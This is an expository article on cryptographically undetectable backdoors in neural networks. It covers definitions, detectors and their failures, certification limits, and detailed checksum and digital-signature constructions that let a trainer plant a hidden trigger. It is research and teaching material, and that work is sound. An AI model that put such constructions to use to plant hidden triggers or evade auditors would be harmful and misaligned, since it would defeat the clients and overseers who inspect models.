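# Undetectable Backdoors in Neural Networks: Constructions from Digital Signatures and Indistinguishability Obfuscation

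## Outsourced training and the cryptography the attack uses

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden mechanism that lets anyone who holds a secret change the network's output at will, while the network appears to work normally to everyone else. The danger arises when one party trains a model and another relies on it. Since 2022, cryptographers have proved that some backdoors evade every efficient test, in certain settings even when the tester can read every weight. The proofs use cryptographic tools, most of which predate deep learning.

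The standard example, described in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022), is a bank (the client) that pays an outside company (the trainer) to train a loan classifier. The classifier takes a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount and returns "approve" or "deny". A dishonest trainer can build it so that a slight change to any application, such as to the last digits of the requested amount, produces an approval. The trainer can then sell customers instructions for making the change. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) gives a version of this example with a "guaranteed approval" service, whose customers make small adjustments to their stated salary or address.

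Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* describes two kinds of companies that outsource training. Some have no machine-learning staff, so they hand over their data and take whatever model comes back. Others know exactly which model they want and lack only the computing power. Companies of the second kind can at least compare the delivered weights with what the agreed procedure should have produced.

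A sensible client will test the model before using it, usually by running it on held-out past applications and counting the errors. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) includes this test in its account of outsourced training, where the client accepts the model only if its accuracy on held-out data reaches a set threshold. The test measures accuracy well but is nearly useless against a backdoor. If a fraction $p$ of the applications the bank might draw are backdoored, then $n$ random tests will include one of them with probability at most $np$. A trainer can use cryptography to reduce $p$ to about $2^{-128}$, so that even a million tests would find a backdoored input with probability less than $10^{-32}$.

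### Adversarial examples, poisoned data and planted backdoors

Small changes that flip a classifier's output also exist in networks that nobody has tampered with. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, called the altered inputs adversarial examples. They took an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, and looked for the smallest change $r$ such that the network assigns the label $l$ to $x + r$. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they approximated it with a standard optimisation routine. The method worked for every sample they tried on every network they studied, including a set of photographs whose altered versions were all classified as ostriches. A person can usually hardly see the changes.

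The same altered images often fool other networks. Szegedy and colleagues altered images of handwritten digits to fool one network, and a smaller network misclassified 20.3 percent of them. Larger random noise caused no errors in the smaller network. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) describes the effect across models that differ in both architecture and training data. An attacker therefore needs no secret, and no accomplice at the company that trained the model, to find an adversarial example. Some computing time and a similar network may be enough.

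Data poisoning happens earlier, during training, and the attacker is whoever supplies the data. In older versions, the attacker only wanted to make the model worse. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) studied a subtler kind, in which the client trains the network honestly on data that an outsider has corrupted. For example, the attacker takes pictures of aeroplanes, changes one pixel in each, and labels them "bird". With 250 such pictures in a dataset with 5,000 per label, the trained network still classified 92 to 93 percent of ordinary test images correctly, as a clean network would, but it put close to 90 percent of test images with the changed pixel in the attacker's chosen class.

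A trainer has far more freedom than a data supplier because the trainer controls the code, the random numbers and the final weights as well as the training set. Poisoning is only one of the methods available. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, therefore lists control of the source code as a separate route to a backdoor and gives outsourced training as the typical case. In the strongest constructions, the trainer also keeps a secret backdoor key, without which nobody can produce a backdoored input.

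A planted backdoor is in a sense an adversarial example that somebody arranged in advance, since the altered loan application gets misclassified. But Goldwasser and colleagues point to several differences. A planted backdoor can exist even if the honest training procedure provably yields models with no adversarial examples. Using it requires the key. It can be planted by tampering only with the random numbers used in training, so a check on every other step finds nothing wrong. The change to the input can also be much smaller. For inputs with $d$ coordinates, they put the distance at about $d^{\epsilon}$ for some small $\epsilon > 0$, compared with about $\sqrt{d}$ for natural adversarial examples. With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\epsilon = 1/4$, that is about 10 compared with 100.

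The distances are only a rough guide because they are growth rates that leave out constant factors. Szegedy and colleagues reported an average distortion of 0.0065 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, for one large image network. This also corresponds to a total distance proportional to $\sqrt{d}$, yet the distortion is invisible. The key is a more reliable difference between a planted backdoor and natural adversarial examples. Any of the bank's applicants with a computer could exploit natural adversarial examples, whereas only the trainer and the trainer's customers can use a planted backdoor.

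### From kleptography to a demand for proofs

Cryptographers had already met a version of this problem in their own products. In the 1990s Adam Young and Moti Yung described how the maker of an encryption device could design it to leak the user's secret key through its normal output, in a form only the maker could read. They called the subject kleptography. In *Cliptography*, Russell, Tang and colleagues (2015) stress that such attacks remain possible even when nobody can tell the subverted system's output from that of a secure "reference implementation". Research on neural network backdoors uses much the same comparison, with an honestly trained model as the reference. Goldwasser and colleagues cite a real case, Dual EC DRBG, a standardised random number generator that turned out to allow a backdoor.

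Work on backdoors in neural networks more or less starts with *BadNets*, in which Gu and colleagues had a malicious trainer add marked, mislabelled images to the training set. For handwritten digits, the mark was a single bright pixel in a corner. The backdoored networks made at most 0.17 percentage points more errors on clean digits than an honest network did, and they gave the attacker's label to more than 99.9 percent of marked digits. In a better-known experiment on traffic signs, the network classified more than 90 percent of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. When the experimenters stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95 percent confidence. The attack used no cryptography. Its only secret was the trigger, so anyone who saw the Post-it note work could use one too.

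Detectors soon followed, including one by Tran and colleagues that relies on a property they reported in "all known backdoor attacks." Their method trains a network on the suspect data and records the activations in one of the later layers for all images with a given label. It then finds the direction in which these activations vary most, removes the images whose activations lie farthest out in that direction, and retrains the network from scratch. The idea is that a network relies heavily on the trigger because it predicts the label so well, which separates the activations of poisoned images from those of clean ones. In their experiments, the method often removed every poisoned image.

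They also proved that the method separates the two groups if the squared distance between their averages is at least $6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned fraction and $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance of both groups in every direction. For 5 percent poison, that means a gap of about eleven standard deviations, which an attacker trying to avoid detection is unlikely to leave.

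An attacker can aim for a smaller gap between poisoned and clean images, and one did so within a year. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports a test of the detector on sets of 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. The detector was expected to flag 135 images in each set, but in most sets it caught none of the poisoned ones, even though the experimenters had told it which class to search. They explain that poisoned and clean images of that class lay close together, without the separation the detector depends on.

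*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reworks the same detector for models of program code, against attacks that always succeed with 1 percent of the data poisoned. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) still relies on the same kind of analysis. A trainer who poisons the data in private can avoid these methods, because the client never receives the poisoned images.

Goldwasser and colleagues called this a cat-and-mouse game and blamed the lack of definitions. Researchers had described backdoors as undetectable when they meant that existing detectors had missed them. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, one of the co-authors, told Quanta Magazine that the field reminded him of cryptography in the 1950s and 1960s, when people built systems that seemed to work but had no theory of why. Vassilev and colleagues make a similar complaint about defences, most of which are used because they appear to work.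 A proof of undetectability would cover all efficient detectors, including those not yet invented.

### Hardness and randomness

Cryptographers call an algorithm, which may be randomized, efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of its input. Comparing every pair among $n$ weights is efficient because it takes about $n^2/2$ steps, but trying every $n$-bit key takes $2^n$ steps and is not efficient. In the second example, the key length $n$ is the security parameter, the number a designer raises to make a scheme harder to break. At $n = 128$, a machine that tries a trillion keys a second would take about $10^{19}$ years to try them all. Each further bit doubles that time but adds little work for honest users.

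A probability is negligible if it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in the security parameter $n$. Kalavasis and colleagues give $1/2^n$ as an example and $1/n^{10}$ as a counterexample. Although $1/n^{10}$ is already below one in $10^{20}$ at $n = 128$, it is not negligible, because an attacker who makes $n^{11}$ attempts, which is still a polynomial number, can expect to succeed about $n$ times. If each attempt has a negligible probability of success, any polynomial number of attempts still has only a negligible chance of succeeding. The definition covers only what happens as $n$ grows, so a proof that uses it does not by itself establish how long a key a bank should demand.

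Computational indistinguishability makes precise the idea that two things look the same. Let $P$ and $Q$ be two distributions, and let $A$ be an efficient algorithm that receives a sample $Z$ and outputs 1 or 0. Its advantage is

$$\left|\Pr_{Z\sim P}[A(Z)=1]-\Pr_{Z\sim Q}[A(Z)=1]\right|.$$

The distributions are computationally indistinguishable if this number is negligible for every efficient $A$. A fair coin and a coin that lands heads 51 percent of the time are distinguishable, because an algorithm that outputs 1 on heads has a constant advantage of 0.01. Tens of thousands of tosses are enough to tell them apart quite reliably. For backdoors, the samples are trained models and $A$ is the auditor who inspects the model for the client.

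One-way functions, the starting point for most of cryptography, can be used to build distributions that differ but are computationally indistinguishable. A one-way function $f$ is easy to compute, but given $f(x)$ for a random $x$, an efficient algorithm has only a negligible chance of finding an input that $f$ maps to the same value. The usual candidate is multiplication of primes. It is easy to multiply 89 by 97 and get 8,633. Recovering 89 and 97 from 8,633 takes longer, and with primes of several hundred digits, no known method for ordinary computers finishes in a reasonable time. The existence of one-way functions is still an assumption, and Kalavasis and colleagues remark that every construction in cryptography rests on the supposed hardness of some problem.

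A pseudorandom generator (PRG), which can be built from any one-way function, stretches a short random seed into a longer string that looks random to every efficient algorithm. Kalavasis and colleagues use one that doubles the length, from $\lambda$ bits to $2\lambda$. With $\lambda = 3$, for example, there are 8 seeds and so at most 8 possible outputs among the 64 six-bit strings. In general, a truly random string of $2\lambda$ bits has at most a $2^{-\lambda}$ chance of being a possible output. The two distributions therefore hardly overlap, and someone with unlimited time could tell them apart by trying every seed, but no efficient algorithm can. A hidden backdoor depends on this gap between what exists and what anyone can feasibly find.

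### Digital signatures and proof by reduction

A digital signature is a string that only one party can produce for a given message and that anyone can check. A signature scheme has three algorithms. Key generation produces a secret signing key and a public verification key. Signing takes the signing key and a message and returns a signature. Verification takes the public key, a message and a claimed signature, and accepts or rejects the signature.

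Leslie Lamport's 1979 scheme uses a one-way function $f$ to sign a one-bit message. The signer picks two random strings $x_0$ and $x_1$, keeps them secret, and publishes $y_0 = f(x_0)$ and $y_1 = f(x_1)$. The signer then reveals $x_0$ to sign the bit 0 or $x_1$ to sign the bit 1. Anyone can verify the signature by applying $f$ to the revealed string and comparing the result with the published value. Each pair of strings can be used for only one signature, and longer messages need a pair for every bit. Later schemes removed the single-use limit. According to Quanta Magazine, Shafi Goldwasser and two colleagues developed the first scheme whose security met the standards of a mathematical proof in 1988.

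A signature scheme is secure if it is unforgeable. The attacker knows the verification key and can request signatures on as many messages as time allows, choosing each message based on earlier answers. The attacker must then have only a negligible chance of producing a valid message-signature pair that the signer did not supply. In the strong version, which Goldwasser and colleagues use, even a new signature on an already signed message counts as a forgery.

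Digital signatures would interest a dishonest trainer because valid pairs of message and signature are extremely rare, anyone can recognise one, and only the holder of the signing key can make one. If the last digits of a loan application contain a signature on the rest of it, a classifier can check for the signature, while the bank has practically no chance of finding a valid one by testing. A signature may be hundreds of bits long, which is more than the last digits of one loan amount can hold, so the application would need many numerical fields with spare digits. A photograph has enough room because it contains hundreds of thousands of colour values.

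How does one prove that nobody can forge? The method is reduction: show how to turn any successful forger into an algorithm that solves a problem believed to be hard. Lamport's scheme is small enough to do it in full. Suppose that some efficient forger sees the public values, asks for a signature on one bit, and then signs the other bit with probability $p$. Somebody who wants to invert $f$ at a given value $y$ can put this forger to work:

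1. Toss a coin to decide whether $y$ will serve as $y_0$ or as $y_1$. Pick a random string, apply $f$ to it, and publish the result as the other value.
2. Wait for the forger to ask for a signature. With probability one half the request concerns the bit whose secret string is known. Reveal that string. Otherwise give up.
3. If the forger now signs the remaining bit, the signature is a string that $f$ maps to $y$.

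The forger cannot tell the two published values apart, so it cannot choose its request to avoid the useful case. The procedure therefore inverts $f$ with probability $p/2$. If $f$ is one-way, $p/2$ is negligible, and so is $p$.

The proofs about backdoors have this form too, with the auditor in place of the forger. Anyone who could tell the backdoored model from an honest one could also break the signature scheme, the generator, or whatever else the construction relies on. The guarantee therefore holds only if the underlying problem is hard. An auditor with a promising new detector, spectral or otherwise, would have to explain how it also solves a problem that cryptographers have failed to solve for years.

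### Why a network can contain cryptography

The trainer needs signature checks to run inside a neural network, and Boolean circuits provide the link. A Boolean circuit takes bits in and gives bits out, using AND, OR and NOT gates joined by wires without loops. For example, the exclusive-or of two bits $x$ and $y$ is (x OR y) AND NOT (x AND y). For inputs of a fixed length, one can write any efficient algorithm that uses no randomness as a circuit of polynomial size, and signature verification is such an algorithm.

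A single artificial neuron can act as a logic gate. The simplest kind, the perceptron, multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. With weights of 1 and 1 and a threshold of 2, it computes AND, because the sum reaches 2 only when both inputs are 1. With the threshold lowered to 1, it computes OR. With a single input, a weight of −1, and a threshold of 0, it computes NOT. To compute exclusive-or, two neurons in a first layer compute "x or y" and "not both", and one neuron in a second layer combines their outputs with AND.

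The same translation works gate by gate for circuits of any size. Goldwasser and colleagues state as a lemma that for every circuit of depth $d$ whose gates each take a bounded number of inputs, a perceptron network of depth $d$ computes the same function. Kalavasis and colleagues extend the translation to the smoother networks in common use, and in both directions, with a small approximation error from rounding real numbers to bits.

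A network can therefore hold a complete signature check in its weights. Gu and colleagues had already considered a cruder design, in which a separate trigger detector is added to an honest network and a final layer lets the detector override the honest output. They rejected it because the client usually fixes the architecture and would notice the extra parts. Gates built from weights of exactly 1 and −1 are also detectable, because they look nothing like the weights ordinary training produces. An auditor can find them by inspecting the network, but not by only submitting applications and seeing the decisions.

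## What counts as an undetectable backdoor

Whether a backdoor is detectable depends on what the auditor sees and on what an honest model would have looked like. Goldwasser and colleagues gave definitions that cover both, and later work mostly builds on them.

### Backdoor and Activate

Formally, a backdoor is a pair of efficient algorithms called Backdoor and Activate. Backdoor does the training. It draws labelled examples from a data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, takes a security parameter $n$, and returns a model $\tilde h$ with a backdoor key $\mathsf{bk}$:

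$$(\tilde h, \mathsf{bk}) \leftarrow \mathbf{Backdoor}^{\mathcal{D}}(n).$$

Activate uses the key to turn an input $x$ into a backdoored input $x'$. For a classifier with the labels −1 and 1, the result must satisfy

$$\|x-x'\|\le\gamma \quad\text{and}\quad \tilde h(x')=-\tilde h(x).$$

The number $\gamma$ limits the size of the change under an agreed measure of distance, such as the number of coordinates that differ. The condition applies to every $x$ in a specified backdoor set, which can contain all inputs. If the model returns a score between −1 and 1, Activate also receives a target of −1 or 1 and must bring the score within $\beta$ of that target. In the bank's case, $x$ is an application that the model would deny, and $x'$ is a nearly identical application that it approves.

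The key may include a copy of the model, so the definition can also cover ordinary adversarial examples. Suppose a trainer trains a model honestly, keeps a copy as the key, and uses a search for adversarial examples as Activate. If the search always succeeds, this is a valid backdoor, and no auditor can detect it because the delivered model was trained honestly. But the trainer gains no advantage, since anyone with the model could run the same search.

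Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, object that the 2022 definitions leave out what an outsider can do without the key. They define a different kind of backdoor, which makes distinct inputs produce nearly the same output, and their definition limits what an outsider can do. For any input, the key holder can find a second input whose output is within $\delta_0$ of the first. An efficient outsider has only a negligible chance of finding even one pair of inputs whose outputs are within $\delta_1$ of each other. They call $\delta_1/\delta_0$ the strength of the backdoor and consider it meaningful only above 1. By their account, a 2022 backdoor for networks with random features (a hidden layer of random, untrained weights) has a strength below 1, so outsiders can do better without the key than the trainer does with it.

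### The choice of baseline

Let Train be the training procedure that the client and the trainer agreed on. Train is randomized, so it produces a distribution of honest models, and Backdoor produces a distribution of backdoored ones. The backdoor is undetectable with respect to Train if, for every data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, these two distributions are computationally indistinguishable. The definition applies to the two procedures rather than to any single model, since either procedure could in principle produce the same weights.

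The definition allows the honest baseline, Train, to be any procedure. If Train ran Backdoor and then deleted the key, every backdoor would be undetectable. An undetectability theorem is therefore stronger when its baseline is more natural. For random features, Goldwasser and colleagues use a published training algorithm as the baseline, and their dishonest trainer changes only how the random numbers are drawn. Kalavasis and colleagues assume that honest trainers also obfuscate their networks before release, so their theorem does not apply if the client refuses obfuscated networks.

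Choosing a distribution of clean models for comparison is hardest when somebody else has already trained the model, because one fixed set of weights is not a distribution. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, create a distribution by adding random noise to the weights of a trained image classifier. Their backdoored model has the same noise plus a faint hidden pattern, and they prove that telling it apart from the model with only noise is as hard as a well-studied statistical problem. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that ordinary training does not produce such noisy weights.

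Choudhary and colleagues argue that the noisy model is clean because, under a condition on how confident the original classifier is, the noise changes none of its predictions. A sound detector should therefore not reject it. The disagreement is about whether a client may reject a harmless model for looking odd. A public model repository probably cannot, since it would reject harmless uploads. A bank that commissions a model can forbid added noise in the contract and reject any model that has it, without disadvantaging an honest trainer. The theorem leaves open whether the bank could recognise the noise.

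### What the auditor can see

Goldwasser and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. At the lowest, the auditor learns only averages over the data, such as the error rate. For a set $Q$ of such measurements and a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the backdoor is undetectable if

$$\left|\mathbb{E}[q(h(X),Y)]-\mathbb{E}[q(\tilde h(X),Y)]\right|\le\varepsilon$$

for every $q$ in $Q$, where $h$ is the honest model and $(X,Y)$ is a random input with its correct label. If $q$ equals 1 when the prediction is wrong and 0 otherwise, the formula compares error rates.

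A black-box auditor can submit any inputs and see the outputs, so an undetectable backdoor cannot use the same trigger in every model. Suppose a trainer makes every backdoored model approve applications for exactly 41,327.19 dollars. Such applications are so rare that the model's average behavior hardly changes, but an auditor who tries that amount finds the backdoor with one query. The definition covers every efficient auditor, including one whose program happens to contain this number, so the trigger must depend on a fresh random key.

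A long random password is enough to make a backdoor undetectable at this level. Kalavasis and colleagues describe a model that checks the least significant bits of the input for a password and, if it is there, returns the output specified by those bits. With an $n$-bit password, an auditor who makes $q$ queries finds it with probability at most about $q/2^n$. But anyone who can read the model's code can find the password there.

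A white-box auditor receives every weight and connection in the model. White-box undetectability implies black-box undetectability, because someone who has the weights can compute the model's answer to any query. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the random-features backdoor stays undetectable even when the auditor also sees the training data and the random numbers that the trainer claims to have used.

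### Computational, statistical and empirical undetectability

Statistical undetectability drops the requirement that the auditor's algorithm be efficient. It uses the total variation distance between the honest and backdoored distributions, which is the largest advantage any test can achieve, however long it runs. Bogdanov and colleagues require this distance to approach zero as the network grows, but not to be negligible, so in one respect their condition is weaker than computational undetectability.

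Bogdanov and colleagues show the difference with a simple test on their own construction. The first layer of an honest network in their setting is an $m\times n$ table of independent standard normal numbers, whose squares add up to $mn$ on average. The backdoor removes nearly all the variation in one direction from each of the $m$ rows, which lowers the average sum by about $m$. With $m=100$ and $n=10{,}000$, the average drops from 1,000,000 to about 999,900, while the sum's standard deviation is about 1,400. An auditor who checks the sum gains an advantage of roughly 0.03. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that, up to a logarithmic factor, no test does better as the network grows.

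That advantage is nearly useless for testing a single model. But an auditor who could examine 2,000 independently made networks, either all honest or all backdoored, could add up the sums and would find a gap of about three standard deviations between the two cases. If the advantage per model were negligible, no polynomial number of models would be enough. Other results have the same weakness. Eggen and colleagues point out that the advantage in a second 2022 construction, for networks with one hidden layer of rectified linear units, tends to zero without being negligible, and the hardness assumption used by Choudhary and colleagues gives no stronger guarantee.

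Even a statistically undetectable backdoor depends on limits to computation. An outsider with unlimited time could find the key by trying every possibility, and the trainer would then have no advantage over the outsider. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore allow the auditor unlimited time when they prove that the models look alike, but limit the outsider to efficient algorithms when they prove that the key is useful.

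Empirical undetectability, the older and looser sense, means that certain detectors have failed. Choudhary and colleagues tested three detectors and measured an average advantage of 0.12, equivalent to being right 56 percent of the time on an even mix of clean and backdoored models. Eggen and colleagues conjecture that their backdoor is undetectable and support this with experiments. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, implemented one of the 2022 constructions and found no sign of a difference in their statistical tests. By default, though, their program drew the weights from an approximation of the distribution that the proof covers.

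### Recognising the model and finding the input

An auditor may be able to recognise a backdoored model without being able to produce a backdoored input. In the classifier with the signature check, for example, the circuit is visible in the weights, but Goldwasser and colleagues show that even someone who holds all the weights cannot efficiently find an input on which the classifier differs from the original model, because that would mean forging a signature. Eggen and colleagues mention a language model that is also not white-box undetectable, but whose backdoor no efficient attacker can trigger, even with the weights.

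With the random-features backdoor, by contrast, an auditor who has all the weights cannot efficiently tell that the model is backdoored. But if Bogdanov and colleagues are right about the backdoor's strength, an outsider can find inputs at least as damaging as the trainer's.

Checking whether a particular input triggers a backdoor is a separate task, and sometimes an easier one. Once the bank has found the signature check in its classifier, it can run it on each incoming application and set aside any that pass. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) model this task as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. The defender receives either the original model with an ordinary random input or a backdoored model with its trigger, and must say which. They include an input because undetectable backdoors exist when the defender must judge a model without one. To give the defender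 a chance, they draw the trigger at random, and the attacker must then build a backdoor that responds to it.

### Non-replicability

A trainer who sells altered applications also runs the risk that customers will learn the method and resell it. A backdoor is non-replicable if seeing backdoored inputs does not help anyone make new ones. Goldwasser and colleagues define this by comparing two adversaries who both receive the full backdoored model.

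The real adversary can also send inputs of their choice to Activate and see the backdoored versions. They may do this any polynomial number of times and base each request on earlier answers. The ideal adversary gets no such help. Each must output a pair $(x^*,\tilde x^*)$ that lies within distance $\gamma$ and receives two different labels. If $p_{\text{real}}$ and $p_{\text{ideal}}$ are their chances of success, then for every efficient real adversary there must be an efficient ideal one such that

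$$p_{\text{real}}-p_{\text{ideal}}\le \text{a negligible function of } n.$$

The definition uses a comparison, rather than requiring that the real adversary fail, because the model may have natural adversarial examples, which anyone can find without using Activate. In that case, no trainer could meet a requirement that the adversary fail.

The real adversary may not use an answer from Activate as $\tilde x^*$. Without this restriction, winning would be trivial. For example, a customer whose application $x_1$ was denied could buy the approved version $\tilde x_1$ and make another small change to it. The change breaks the signature, so the model most likely denies the result. That denied application and $\tilde x_1$ form a new pair with different labels, but the customer has learned nothing about getting another application approved.

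If outsiders can already find adversarial examples every time, $p_{\text{ideal}}$ is 1 and every backdoor counts as non-replicable, even one where $x'=x+\mathsf{bk}$ and a customer can recover the key by subtracting $x$ from $x'$. The definition is most informative when honest training produces models with no adversarial examples. Non-replicability then means that every input has a backdoored version nearby, but nobody without the key can efficiently find a new one.

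The table compares four designs. The last three rows follow a comparison by Kalavasis and colleagues.

| Design | Honest baseline | Undetectable to an auditor with | Non-replicable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random password in the code | Any training procedure | Queries only | No |
| Signature check | Any training procedure | Queries only | Yes |
| Tampered random features | Training on honest random features | The full model | No |
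| Signature check under obfuscation | Any training procedure followed by obfuscation | The full model | Yes |

### Accuracy tests

Undetectability implies that a backdoored model is about as accurate as an honest one. An auditor can draw one past application with its correct outcome, run the model on it, and output 1 if the model is wrong. This auditor's advantage is exactly the difference between the average error rates of honest and backdoored models. That difference must be negligible if the backdoor is undetectable to auditors who can only query the model.

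The same argument works for anything else the bank can measure efficiently, such as the rate of wrongful denials among applicants under 30. An honest model and a backdoored one pass any such test equally often.

The same argument can be used in reverse to check claims of undetectability. The backdoored classifiers of Choudhary and colleagues were roughly 1.5 to 8 percentage points less accurate than the clean originals. If the added noise leaves every prediction unchanged, the noisy baseline is as accurate as the original, and a few thousand labelled images would be enough to tell it from the backdoored version. So at the network sizes they tested, either the noise changes some predictions or the guarantee, which concerns ever larger networks, does not yet hold.

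### Robustness tests and certificates

The consequence for robustness is more surprising. Suppose that Train always returns a perfectly robust classifier, in which no change of size $\gamma$ or less alters any label. Suppose also that it has an undetectable backdoor that works on every input. Let $V$ be an efficient test that takes a model and outputs "robust" or "not robust". Since $V$ could serve as an auditor,

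$$\Pr[V(\tilde h)=\text{robust}]\ \ge\ \Pr[V(h)=\text{robust}]-\text{a negligible amount}.$$

If an efficient robustness test $V$ nearly always passes the honest models, it nearly always passes the backdoored ones too, even though every input to a backdoored model has an adversarial example. Goldwasser and colleagues stress that this holds for any robust training method, including future ones, if such a backdoor exists for it. Black-box undetectable backdoors exist for every training procedure if one-way functions exist, so no efficient test that only makes queries can certify robustness. The result is weaker for tests that can inspect the weights, because white-box undetectable backdoors are known only for particular training procedures.

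Some tests of this second kind come with a proof. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey, defines a certificate as a radius around an input within which the model's classification cannot change. One way to get a certificate is to bound how fast the model's score can change. If the score moves by at most 2 for each unit of distance, and an application's score is 3 above the threshold for approval, no change to the application smaller than 1.5 can turn the approval into a denial. This includes any change a key holder might make.

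A correct certificate therefore rules out any backdoor that works within its radius. If the client can efficiently certify the honest models at some input in the backdoor set, with a radius larger than $\gamma$, then a backdoored model will fail the same check and the client can detect it. Train then has no white-box undetectable backdoor of size $\gamma$. If Train does have one, every efficient and correct certification method must fail to produce such a certificate for nearly all of its honest models, however robust they are.

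In practice, much depends on whether the honest models are easy to certify. Checking exactly whether any change within a given radius alters the label is NP-complete for networks of rectified linear units, according to *Lipschitz Thinking*. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) notes that hard cases often can't be solved with a reasonable amount of computation. Faster methods give a correct but pessimistic bound. The one that needs the least computation, described in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), replaces each input value with a range and calculates layer by layer what ranges the outputs can take. Any network it certifies is robust, but it can fail to certify some robust networks. A client could ask for a model trained to pass such a check, or use smoothing, which averages the model's outputs over noisy copies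 of the input.

A certificate guarantees that the label stays the same near an input, but not that the label is correct. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a tax authority whose fraud detector contains a secret blacklist. The trainer can corrupt the labels of all inputs near a chosen person's tax return with no noticeable loss of overall accuracy. A certificate for that return would then be valid even though the label is wrong.

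Certificates also offer no protection against the backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues, which changes every coordinate of an input by 1 but leaves the output nearly unchanged. A certificate limits how far the output can move after a small input change, so it doesn't prevent an attack that makes the output move too little after a large one. Their theorem even assumes that all the layers after the first have bounded sensitivity, so a network can have both this backdoor and valid certificates.

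## Backdoors from digital signatures

Goldwasser and colleagues prove by construction that, if one-way functions exist, every training procedure has a black-box undetectable backdoor. The trainer leaves the honestly trained network unchanged and adds a second circuit beside it. This circuit tests each input for a rare pattern and overrides the output when the pattern is present. This works on any finished classifier, even without the training data, and the simplest version uses no cryptography.

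### A checksum as the trigger

Suppose that a network $N$ answers 0 or 1 for inputs with $d$ real coordinates. The trainer splits the coordinates into $n$ groups $I_1,\dots,I_n$ of nearly equal size and draws $n$ random secret bits $v_1,\dots,v_n$. Let $\mathrm{sgn}(x_j)$ be 1 if $x_j$ is zero or positive and 0 if it is negative. The parity of a group is 1 if an odd number of its sign bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. The checksum $c(x)$ equals 1 when every group's parity matches its secret bit:

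$$c(x)=\bigwedge_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\bigoplus_{j\in I_i}\mathrm{sgn}(x_j)=v_i\Big).$$

The trainer also picks one coordinate, $x_{\text{out}}$, to carry the desired answer. A selector at the end of the network returns $N(x)$ if $c(x)=0$ and $\mathrm{sgn}(x_{\text{out}})$ if $c(x)=1$. Perceptrons can compute the checksum and the selector because both are Boolean circuits.

A fixed input $x$ satisfies the checksum with probability $2^{-n}$, because $x$ has a single pattern of $n$ parities and $c(x)=1$ only if the random string $v$ equals that pattern. Until an auditor queries an input that satisfies the checksum, every answer matches that of $N$, so finding such an input by queries is as hard as guessing a random $n$-bit password.

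The probability of $2^{-n}$ comes from the trainer's random choice of $v$, so it holds however the inputs are distributed. This matters because real data can be very lopsided. If every field in a loan application is positive, for example, all applications have the same parities. Then either all of them trigger the backdoor, with probability $2^{-n}$, or none do.

Activating the backdoor takes at most $n+1$ sign flips. The trainer first gives $x_{\text{out}}$ the desired sign, then flips one other coordinate in each group whose parity doesn't match its secret bit. Suppose there are 12 coordinates in three groups of four, the secret bits are 1, 0 and 1, and the input's sign bits are 1011, 0110 and 1100. The parities are 1, 0 and 0, so only the third group is wrong. If $x_{\text{out}}$ is the first coordinate and the trainer wants the answer 0, flipping it makes the first group's parity wrong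 too. The trainer then flips one more coordinate in the first group and one in the third, making three flips in total. With $n=128$, the limit is 129 flips, however many coordinates the input has.

Flipping signs leaves each coordinate's magnitude unchanged, but going from 0.9 to −0.9 is still a large change. To keep changes small, a careful trainer would flip the coordinate nearest zero in each group. In a loan application or a photograph, where negative values make no sense, the trainer would have to use another bit, such as whether the last digit is odd.

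Anyone who reads the network can copy this backdoor, because the wiring contains the groups and the secret bits. Customers can also learn it from examples. If three purchased inputs satisfy the checksum, the exclusive-or of their sign patterns also satisfies it, since $v\oplus v\oplus v=v$. With roughly $d$ examples that are varied enough, a customer can use linear algebra to recover both the groups and the secret bits.

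*Interactive Simulations of Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2024) describes a web page where users can try a checksum backdoor on a small network. Clicking a button flips the label of every test point whose checksum equals the secret key. The page labels this "digital signature verification", but a checksum offers no protection against forgery.

### Replacing the checksum with a signature

To stop copying, Goldwasser and colleagues replace the checksum with a signature check. Let $h$ be an honest model that takes $d$ bits and returns a score between −1 and 1. The trainer generates a signing key $\mathsf{sk}$ and a verification key $\mathsf{vk}$, and reads each input as three parts $(w,y,\sigma)$. The last part, $\sigma$, has the length of a signature, $n$ bits. The middle part, $y$, is a single bit, and $w$ is everything else. The backdoored model is

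$$\tilde h(w,y,\sigma)=\begin{cases}(-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w,y) \text{ under } \mathsf{vk},\\ h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If a score of 1 means "approve", then $y=0$ requests an approval and $y=1$ a denial.

The backdoor key is the signing key. To activate the backdoor, the trainer keeps $w$, sets $y$ to the desired answer, signs $(w,y)$, and writes the signature over the last $n$ bits. The score then equals the target exactly. At most $n+1$ bits change, so the Euclidean distance from the original input is at most $\sqrt{n+1}$.

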